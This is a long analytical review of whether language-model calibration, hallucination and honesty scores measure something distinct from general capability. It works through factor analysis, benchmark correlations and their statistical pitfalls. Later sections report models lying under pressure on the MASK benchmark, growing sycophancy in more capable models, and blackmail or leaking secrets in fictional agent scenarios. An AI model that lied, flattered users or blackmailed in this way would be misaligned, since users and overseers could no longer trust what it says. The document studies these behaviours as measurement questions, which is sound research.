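Overconfidence is the best candidate for a calibration trait separate from general ability. Mean confidence is more reliable, but it doesn't measure calibration, since someone who is 80 per cent confident on average may be right 80 per cent of the time or 50. Confidence discrimination mostly reflects how good a person is at the task. Metacognitive efficiency would be a more interesting trait, but its scores change too much from day to day to support strong claims about individuals yet.

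There is less evidence that overconfidence lasts for years. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* found that total scores on decision-making tests at ages 19 and 30 correlated even after controlling for cognitive ability, but confidence was only one part of those tests.

Method variance is a more serious concern. Pallier and colleagues varied the subject and format of the questions, but participants always gave their confidence as a percentage. Some people may prefer high numbers regardless of how sure they are. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether people who give high percentages also bet more on their answers, or are less willing to skip a question when a wrong answer loses points.

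## General capability as a statistical factor across models

The studies of people could relate calibration to ability because psychologists already had well-tested measures of it. Researchers who study language models usually have to build a capability score from benchmark results. Their method and choice of models affect how much of the variation in calibration the score seems to leave unexplained.

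### From a table of scores to a single number

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compiled one with 591 models and 12 tests, of which three are enough for an illustration. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and a US history test asks about written passages. Their correlations across the models were:

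| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. It first converts each score to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average model, and requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. For these three tests, the first principal component is

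$$C = 0.58\,z_{\text{HellaSwag}} + 0.54\,z_{\text{GSM8K}} + 0.61\,z_{\text{history}}$$

Each of the three standardized tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. *C* has a variance of 2.39, so it accounts for 80 per cent of the total. A hypothetical model that scores 93 per cent on HellaSwag, 61 per cent on GSM8K and 97 per cent on US history is about 1, 2 and 1 standard deviations above average on those tests, respectively. Its *C* is 2.27. The standard deviation of *C* is 1.54, so the model is about 1.5 standard deviations above average in general capability.

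Factor analysis instead assumes that each score has a part due to a shared factor and a part unique to the test, which includes measurement error. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings on the factor, so for GSM8K

$$\lambda_{\text{GSM8K}}^2 = \frac{0.58 \times 0.67}{0.82} = 0.47$$

The loadings are 0.69 for GSM8K, 0.84 for HellaSwag and 0.97 for US history. Their squares average 0.71, so the factor explains 71 per cent of the variance. PCA gave 80 per cent for the same data because it counts some of each test's unique variation as general capability. Percentages from the two methods therefore aren't directly comparable.

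One factor will fit almost any three positively correlated tests, as it did the three rationality tasks in the Atlanta study. With more tests, researchers must decide how many factors to keep. They often use parallel analysis, in which they extract components from a table of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real data, then keep only the real components that are larger than the matching random ones.

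### How many dimensions there are

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models. It covered 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks, and found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (mainly predicting the next word). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling at only 0.22. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. The fit was poor, which isn't surprising with barely more models than tasks. Since developers now give nearly all chatbots this extra training, the result is mainly of historical interest.

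Larger samples have usually produced one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. Their general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, and tests of knowledge and reading also shared a weaker factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a first component that explains 79 per cent in a recent sample of frontier models (the most capable available).

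In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half of the variance in scores, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied, covering video and computer use as well as mathematics and programming. A second component, which was borderline significant, combined strength in agentic tasks (multi-step jobs with tools) with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

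This second component seems to reflect one company's priorities, which is a warning for calibration researchers. Scores on several calibration tests could likewise correlate mainly because one developer's models do well on all of them. The correlation would reflect a real difference between models, but it would be poor evidence of a trait that varies across models in general.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They found that many partly because they kept every factor that explained more variance than a single test would, and because they assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which tends to split a general factor into pieces. Some of the eight are weak. For example, the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" was 0.38, so that factor explained only 14 per cent of the variance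 in its best test. But all eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed 30 per cent of the models.

A measure of overall quality may still not need eight dimensions. Maimon and colleagues compared their eight skill scores with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills correlated 0.73 with the Arena ranking, while a plain average of the benchmark scores correlated 0.86. They attribute the plain average's success to a few benchmarks that happen to match what Arena voters prefer.

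### Whether the general factor is just size

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, one factor explained 72 per cent of the shared variance, and size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which accounts for size, three factors replace the dominant one and explain 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

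However, the same statistical model without size gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore broke up because the scores were transformed in a way that stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, not because of the adjustment for size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. An AI model may also be more capable *because* it is bigger, so the general factor can be real even if it is linked to size. For calibration research, size is a poor substitute for a capability score, since it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

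Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) later compared possible structures directly in *AI Cartography*. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, given by over 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard that Kearns used. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify each structure in advance and test how well it fits. They preferred a bifactor model, which has a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone, so the general factor provided most of the predictive power.

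The general factor rose reliably with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, didn't, and it depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model. This matters for calibration because a model has to follow instructions to state its confidence as a percentage when asked.

The studies imply different numbers of controls:

| Study | Sample | Dimensions found | What to control for |
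|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three | All three, at least for early models |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | A general factor; knowledge and reading | Two dimensions |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Eight | Up to eight dimensions |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight benchmark scores | One large, one borderline | One dimension, perhaps two |
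| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Five, of which three are large | Three dimensions, plus size |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, six benchmarks | A general factor and one per benchmark | The general factor, plus any specific skill that the calibration test requires |

Adding controls can make a correlation less precise. With 20 models, a correlation that controls for eight dimensions is no more precise than a simple correlation from 12 models. A sensible approach is to control for the general factor first, then add factual knowledge and instruction following if there are enough models, and report whether the result changes.

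### Why models are not independent test-takers

The usual margins of error assume that each model is an independent draw from some population. But people often make a new model by training an existing one a little further or merging several, and they also train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. Even models with no common ancestor may have learned from much of the same web text, and developers tend to reuse their training methods. Hardy and colleagues call the result "pseudo-replication", because near-copies are counted as if they were separate evidence.

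Common ancestry isn't always obvious from a model's name. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models that share an architecture and descend from only six separately trained base models. Its tests detect that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

The loss of information can be large. Suppose *n* models come from families of *m* models each, and let $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ be the shares of the variance in capability and in calibration that lie between families. For estimating the correlation between the two scores, the models are worth roughly

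$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent ones. With 300 models in 15 families of 20, and 80 per cent of the variance in both scores between families, the effective number is only 23. If the two traits were unrelated, 300 independent models would give a correlation within 0.11 of zero 95 per cent of the time. With 23, that margin is 0.41.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by looking for similar names. Their results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that duplicates hadn't distorted the correlations much. How precise the correlations are remains uncertain, since models with different names can still be closely related.

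Known ancestry may not capture all the dependence between models either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently pairs of models generate text. Across 30 models, this measure helped predict which pairs failed together, even after accounting for inferred lineage.

### Release dates and frontier-only samples

Two scores can rise together over time without affecting each other. Suppose developers make models more capable by using more computing power, and separately make them better calibrated because customers complain about confident mistakes. If capability and calibration each correlate 0.8 with release date and have no other connection, the correlation between them will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

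Epoch AI raises the same problem about capability itself. It describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

With *x* for capability, *y* for calibration and *t* for release date, a partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that release date can account for:

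$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

In this example the result is zero, as it should be. But the adjustment can remove too much. If newer models are better calibrated because they are more capable, the adjustment discards much of the evidence for this by removing the differences between generations. Studies should report the correlation both with and without the adjustment.

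Comparing only the latest frontier models reduces the problem of dates, but it also narrows the range of capability, which weakens correlations. If *r* is the correlation among all models, and *u* is the standard deviation of capability in the selected group divided by that among all models, the correlation in the selected group will be about

$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

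A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.37 if the frontier models vary only 40 per cent as much in capability.

Selection can even create a correlation between capability and calibration. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests. If a company releases a model only when its combined capability and calibration exceed a threshold, the less capable models it releases will tend to be well calibrated, which lowers the correlation among released models.

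### Comparing models within families and periods

The simplest way to correct for shared ancestry is to treat each model family as one unit, either by averaging its models' scores or by resampling whole families when calculating margins of error. Hardy and colleagues instead included a random effect for each contributor to the leaderboard, which lets all of a contributor's models be better or worse than expected by the same amount. Contributors accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 4 per cent for model architecture.

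Researchers can also compare small, medium and large models that one developer released together. Their release dates and most of their training methods are roughly the same, so industry-wide trends can't explain a link between capability and calibration. But their capability will differ mostly because of size, so the result may not apply to capability gained in other ways, such as longer training.

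Comparing different developers' models from the same few months covers more varied training methods than comparing models within a family, but often a narrower range of capability. A link that appears both within families and within periods is much more convincing than one that appears only in a pooled sample.

A model's release date is hard to separate completely from its family. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a family tree from models' responses, without using their release dates, and the tree largely matches the order in which model families appeared between 2023 and 2025.

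### Correlations that disappeared with more models

Small samples of models cause problems even when every score is reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its specificity is the share of harmless records that the model judges harmless. Another, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks, and its safety score is higher when they complete less of them. Wang and colleagues also measured knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

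Two rank correlations changed drastically as more models were added. The intervals below come from the standard approximation, which converts *r* to $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts back. This method assumes the models are independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

| Correlation of R-Judge specificity with | Smaller sample | 95% interval | Larger sample | 95% interval |
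|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | −0.94 to 0.22 | 0.02 (18 models) | −0.45 to 0.48 |
| MMLU | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.43 to 0.97 | 0.16 (20 models) | −0.30 to 0.56 |

The positive correlation across seven models between recognizing harmless behaviour and willingness to do harm may have been due to chance. Its interval included zero, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The MMLU result is more worrying because the interval from nine models excludes the later figure of 0.16, which makes ordinary sampling error a less likely explanation. The first nine models may have been unlike the later ones.

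Even the larger samples are small, since by the same approximation it takes about 100 independent models to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.2. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) suggests that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, based on a correlation of 0.04 between two benchmarks. But it included correlations when as few as five models had both scores, and with five models the 95% interval around 0.04 would run from −0.87 to 0.89.

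Wang and colleagues found split-half reliabilities of 0.99 for R-Judge specificity and 0.96 for both AgentHarm and MMLU, so unreliable scores don't explain the changes they saw. The results did depend on which models were in the sample. When they left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation of 0.02 changed to values between −0.22 and 0.39.

R-Judge's correlation with general capability also depended on the scoring method, as calibration results do. Across the same 20 models, its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, correlated 0.71 with MMLU, while its specificity correlated 0.16.

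Wang and colleagues then checked whether capability predicted how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the difference between the two figures was within the margin of error. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged −0.14 and was positive for some developers and negative for others. Developers still differed considerably after adjustment for capability. If calibration follows the same pattern, a model's developer may predict its calibration better than its capability score does.

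## Calibration and hallucination scores compared with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy as part of a study of whether the benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety mostly measure capability. They tested 26 chat models, which are trained to answer users, and 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. From twelve capability benchmarks they extracted a first principal component, which explained 71 per cent of the variance among the chat models and 78 per cent among the base models. They then compared this component with each safety benchmark using rank correlation, which depends only on the models' order. Different capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 among the chat models, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

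For calibration they departed from this method and used accuracy on the same questions instead of the general capability score. With the signs arranged so that a positive figure means more accurate models are better calibrated, the correlations were:

| Models and test | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 0.955 | 0.201 |
| Base models, MMLU | 0.986 | 0.025 |
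| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.152 |

Both columns come from the same answers and confidence figures, so the contrast can only come from the choice of score. The Brier score includes the refinement term, which is much larger than the calibration term for typical models. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with the same confidence every time and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other options. If it is perfectly calibrated, raising its accuracy from 25 to 80 per cent improves its Brier score (summed over the options) from 0.75 to 0.35. Increasing its overconfidence from 10 to 20 percentage points worsens the score by only 0.04. Ranking models by Brier score therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, unless they differ enormously in calibration.

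Ren and colleagues concluded that RMS error clearly measures something distinct from accuracy. That conclusion depends on the low correlations in the right-hand column, which are less reliable than they appear.

### How firm the low correlation is

If all 26 chat models went into the correlation of 0.20, its 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.55, assuming the models are independent. Eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is greater. The data are compatible both with no relationship and with one nearly as strong as that between two capability benchmarks.

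Ren and colleagues also measured calibration on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions. These are the correlations between accuracy and RMS error, with the signs arranged as before:

| Test | Base models | Chat models | 95% interval, chat models | Chat models after temperature tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.55 | −0.08 |
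| PIQA | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.11 to 0.73 | −0.07 |
| MedQA | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.31 |

The paper says that the results did not change significantly by dataset, which is fair given the wide intervals. But the MMLU figures in the main text are the lowest for both kinds of model, and two of the other four exceed the paper's threshold of 0.40. A better summary is that calibration error has a weak to moderate link with accuracy in these models.

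Temperature tuning rescales all of a model's confidence figures by a single number so that they better match its accuracy, without changing its answers. On MMLU and PIQA, the correlation between calibration and accuracy for chat models disappeared after this adjustment. The two may have been linked mainly through each model's general level of confidence, which the adjustment corrects. This explanation is tentative because there were so few models, and MedQA doesn't fit it well.

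Using accuracy in place of the capability score adds more uncertainty. Among the chat models, MMLU accuracy correlated 0.83 with the capability score. If MMLU accuracy also correlates 0.20 with calibration, the natural guess for the correlation between capability and calibration is 0.17, but the published figures are consistent with anything from −0.38 to 0.71.

The correlation could also be low because the relationship is curved. Suppose three models always give 60 per cent confidence and have accuracies of 40, 60 and 80 per cent. Their calibration errors are 20, 0 and 20 points. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error is zero, although accuracy completely determines the error. Something like this could happen on MMLU, where weak models are close to guessing and strong ones get most questions right.

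Measurement noise is a smaller worry here. Ren and colleagues gave no reliability figures for calibration error, but MMLU has thousands of questions, so luck on individual questions can't matter much. Even if reliability were as low as 0.5, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.20 to 0.28.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Results are very different on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, mostly by academics, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, whereas Ren and colleagues used the probabilities models assigned to the answer options. In December 2026, the exam's Scale Labs leaderboard listed accuracy and RMS calibration error for 53 models, with accuracies from 3 to 55 per cent.

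Across these models, accuracy and calibration error correlate −0.83, with a 95% interval of −0.90 to −0.73 if the models are independent. With the sign reversed to match the earlier tables, that is four times the figure for chat models on MMLU. The best-fitting line, in percentage points, is

$$\text{calibration error} \approx 84 - 1.02 \times \text{accuracy}$$

If every model gave 84 per cent confidence with every answer, the line would be almost the same, at 84 minus accuracy. The formula for calibration error would therefore produce roughly this strong a correlation if models differed in what they knew but set their confidence in the same way. The correlation is poor evidence that more capable models are better at judging their own answers.

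The leaderboard doesn't give mean confidence, but an overconfident model's mean confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its RMS error, because RMS error is never smaller than overconfidence. This upper limit averages 83 per cent and has almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). In the study of Air Force recruits by Pallier and colleagues, recruits who knew more were also more confident, so overconfidence didn't fall steeply as ability rose. The models on this leaderboard differ far more in knowledge than the recruits did, and their confidence doesn't seem to rise with knowledge.

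Accuracy still leaves 31 per cent of the variance in calibration error unexplained. The typical distance from the line is about 9.5 points, and some pairs of models with similar accuracy are much further apart. These are among the starkest:

| Accuracy of the two models (%) | Calibration error of each (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 and 46.4 | 20 and 51 | 31 |
| 20.3 and 21.6 | 34 and 72 | 38 |
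| 19.2 and 19.4 | 39 and 65 | 26 |
| 7.9 and 8.0 | 70 and 83 | 13 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the model with 46.4 per cent accuracy and an error of 51 points. Gaps this large can't be due to chance, since Scale Labs gives margins of error of 2 points or less for accuracy, and calibration error on 2,500 questions should be about as precise. The two models in the top row differ greatly in how far their confidence can be trusted, and a buyer who compared only their accuracy would miss this. A single leaderboard can't show whether that difference would persist on another test.

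Among the 11 models with accuracy above 30 per cent, the correlation with accuracy is only −0.40, with an interval from −0.81 to 0.26. A weaker correlation is expected in this group because it covers a narrower range of capability. By the formula given earlier, the correlation of −0.83 across all the models should shrink to about −0.6, which is within the interval. The weaker correlation is therefore not evidence that calibration has become separate from capability in the strongest models.

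The selection of the exam's questions also affects the scores. The makers accepted a question with an exact answer for human review only if several frontier models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80 per cent confidence and gets 800 right. If the makers keep only the 200 it got wrong, it will have zero accuracy on the exam and a calibration error of 80 points. The first models on the leaderboard had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10 per cent, which Scale Labs calls strong evidence of confabulation. Some of that error was probably real overconfidence, but the filter would have produced high errors even without it. Later models were not used to filter the questions, so they should do better on both accuracy and calibration for that reason alone, which strengthens the correlation between the two.

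Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer will have a lower accuracy score and a higher measured calibration error. The effect will be largest for the most knowledgeable models, because they answer more of these questions correctly.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated at equal accuracy

Newer models have much lower calibration errors on this exam. In April 2025, Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported that those two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. To find out how much of the improvement since then comes from accuracy, one can compare the 33 models that were on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025 with the 22 that have joined since and have calibration scores:

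| | On the leaderboard in August 2025 | Added by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 33 | 22 |
| Mean accuracy | 10% | 29% |
| Mean calibration error | 74 points | 53 points |
| Accuracy plus calibration error | 84 | 82 |
| Mean calibration error at 18–25% accuracy | 56 points (7 models) | 57 points (5 models) |

Average calibration error was 21 points lower in the newer models than in the older ones, while average accuracy was 19 points higher. If the newer models had been more accurate but kept the same confidence, the error would have fallen by 19 points, so better confidence estimates could account for only about two points of the drop. In the range of accuracy where older and newer models overlap most, the newer models were no better calibrated.

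The comparison at equal accuracy involves only 12 models, with errors from 34 to 72 points, so it could easily miss an improvement of ten points. It also compares older frontier models with newer ones that were behind the frontier, and developers may have put less work into those newer models. One newer model has 46.5 per cent accuracy and the lowest error on the leaderboard, 20 points. This suggests that a developer can combine high accuracy with much better calibration, but most haven't done so yet.

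### Forecasting questions

Forecasting benchmarks ask a model for the probability of a future event, such as a rise in interest rates by June. Because the events haven't happened yet, the answers can't be in the training data, and benchmark designers can't filter out the questions that models get right. Both are advantages over exams for measuring calibration.

Such benchmarks usually rank models by the Brier score. In forecasting, the outcome is whether the event happened, so the score's uncertainty term is the same for every model that forecasts the same questions. If 400 of 1,000 events happen, the term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all of them. On an exam, the term depends on the model's accuracy, because the outcome is whether the model was right.

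Knowledge still affects the Brier score through resolution. If 400 of 1,000 events happen, a model that gives every event a 40 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A better-informed model might give 80 per cent to 400 events, of which 320 happen, and 13.3 per cent to the other 600, of which 80 happen. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.13. If more capable models get better Brier scores on a forecasting benchmark, they may simply know more about the world. The benchmark provides evidence about calibration only if it reports the calibration term separately.

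### Declining to answer

Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience benchmark lets models decline to answer, so it provides evidence that doesn't depend on stated confidence. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An AI agent built on GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions using authoritative sources. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results for models from the same family.

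They first published results for 36 models in November 2025. The four below show how differently models can behave (the index figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku follow from the other two columns):

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | About −10 |

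Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered about 49 per cent of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 39 per cent for Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but still got a better index score because it guessed much less often.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten capability benchmarks. They concluded that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict either strong factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Their evidence is a plot and some exceptions. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the reverse. They gave no correlation, and exceptions are weak evidence without one. Two scores that correlate at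 0.7 still rank about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

Larger models were more accurate, but not consistently less prone to hallucination. This fits the idea that a model's guessing depends more on how developers train it than on how much knowledge it contains.

Repeating their comparison with current figures would be partly circular, because AA-Omniscience was added to the Intelligence Index in version 4.0, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports. It makes up 15 per cent of version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, with 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for the hallucination rate (subtracted from 1). A model that cut its hallucination rate from 80 to 10 per cent would gain 3.5 points on the Intelligence Index without improving at anything else. The overlap is too small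 to create a strong correlation by itself, but researchers should still leave AA-Omniscience out of the capability score.

### Why independence from capability is not enough

A score can be unrelated to capability and still be a poor guide to quality, as the newest standings show. In Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 standings, the one-billion-parameter model that declined to answer almost every question had the lowest hallucination rate, while frontier models led the index. In October, a revised version of the benchmark replaced the original, with 3,000 questions and without many of those that had become too easy. By December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, another tiny model,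 at 8 per cent.

A very low hallucination rate can therefore belong to a strong model or a very weak one. If both kinds of model have low rates, the correlation with capability may be close to zero, but this wouldn't mean that the rate measures a single trait such as humility. Ren and colleagues point out more generally that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. For example, the number of commas in a model's answers might also be unrelated to capability.

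The hallucination rate can even get worse when a model learns something. With *a* for accuracy and *h* for the hallucination rate, the index is

$$\text{Index} = 100\,[\,a - h(1-a)\,]$$

Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best net score, had an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. This means it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, but those wrong answers amount to only 12 per cent of all the questions.

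An invented example shows how this can happen. A model faces 1,000 questions, then learns the answers to 400 that it used to decline:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 200 | 500 | 29% | 10 |
| After | 700 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 50 |

The model makes exactly the same mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate more than doubles because it declines fewer questions. Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's models on the original version of the benchmark. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 31 per cent of all the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of 48 per cent. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 24 per cent wrongly, but its accuracy of 67 per cent and index of 43 imply a hallucination rate of about 73 per cent.

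These scores contain little noise. Artificial Analysis reports that net scores on the public and private questions of the revised version correlate at 0.991 across 86 models. It gives no such figure for the hallucination rate, but even a model that misses only 600 questions would have a standard error of about two points. The problem is that the net score rises with knowledge, while the hallucination rate depends on how many questions the model has left to decline.

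Comparing models with the same accuracy avoids both difficulties. At a given accuracy, the formula makes the index fall steadily as the hallucination rate rises, so the two scores must rank models in the same order. The clearest case is GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both had 39 per cent accuracy in 2025. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 17 points higher, which put its index about ten points lower.

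## Honesty and truthfulness scores compared with capability

A model can do better on truthfulness tests just by knowing more, as it can on AA-Omniscience's net score. The best-known test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds, that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that scores on a multiple-choice version correlated 0.81 with general capability among the 26 chat models and 0.70 among the base models. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

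If *k* is the share of questions on which a model's belief is true, and *h* is how often it says what it believes, then roughly

$$\text{truthfulness} \approx k \times h$$

Chat models have little reason to lie on TruthfulQA, so *h* is probably close to 1 for most of them. If *h* varies between 0.95 and 1 across models and *k* varies between 0.4 and 0.8, a perfectly honest model with the least knowledge will score 0.40, while the least honest model will score 0.76 if it has the most knowledge. Nearly all the variation in scores would then come from knowledge.

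TruthfulQA scores haven't always risen with capability. In early tests, larger models did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, and the trend reversed only with models that were larger still. The questions were the same, so even a correlation of 0.81 in one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Sycophancy

The same analysis gave nearly the opposite result for sycophancy: more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The test measures how often a model repeats the answer its user prefers, and a higher score means less sycophancy. Scores correlated with capability at −0.67 among the chat models and −0.66 among the base models.

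Ren and colleagues class the correlation of −0.67 between capability and scores on a sycophancy test as low. More capable models do worse on the test, so it can't be used to present capability gains as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing". But the sign doesn't affect whether sycophancy is separate from capability, because a correlation of either −0.67 or +0.67 means that the two rankings share about 45 per cent of their variance.

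Training models to please users can't be the whole explanation, because base models haven't had that training. A model has to work out what a user wants to hear before it can say it, and more capable models may be better at this. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since.

### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty without rewarding knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples starts with a proposition that has a blank to fill in, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", for which the correct figure is 11.4 per cent. The test then goes through these steps:

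1. A pressure prompt, written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, neutral questions find out what the model believes. The researchers ask the same question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
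3. A second language model, acting as judge, reads each reply and extracts the value it gives for the proposition.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. It records a lie if they differ and an honest answer if they match. Evasive replies and missing beliefs form a third category.

A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 15 per cent, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. The researchers skip the belief questions in about a quarter of the examples because the prompt supplies the relevant facts.

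The automated judge's labels matched hand labels in 86.4 per cent of cases, in a check of 150 examples. If the judge's errors are equally common for all models, they will make the differences between models less clear without changing the order much.

Across 27 models, the known or estimated amount of computation used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent.

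### Why small models look honest

With 27 independent models, a correlation of −0.60 has a 95% interval of about −0.80 to −0.28. The uncertainty is greater than that, because 21 of the 32 models in the full results belong to the Llama or Qwen series. Even so, a correlation of zero would be surprising. The scoring of models that don't know much is a more serious problem.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evasion and missing beliefs count in its favour. Consider two invented models that are equally inclined to lie. Whenever they have a stable belief, they contradict it half the time:

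| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stable belief | 40% | 90% |
| Lies | 20% | 45% |
| Openly honest | 20% | 45% |
| Honesty score (share without a lie) | 80% | 55% |
| Honest share of honest answers and lies | 50% | 50% |

The small model scores 25 points higher only because it has fewer beliefs to contradict. If the score were the share of openly honest answers, the large model would score 25 points higher.

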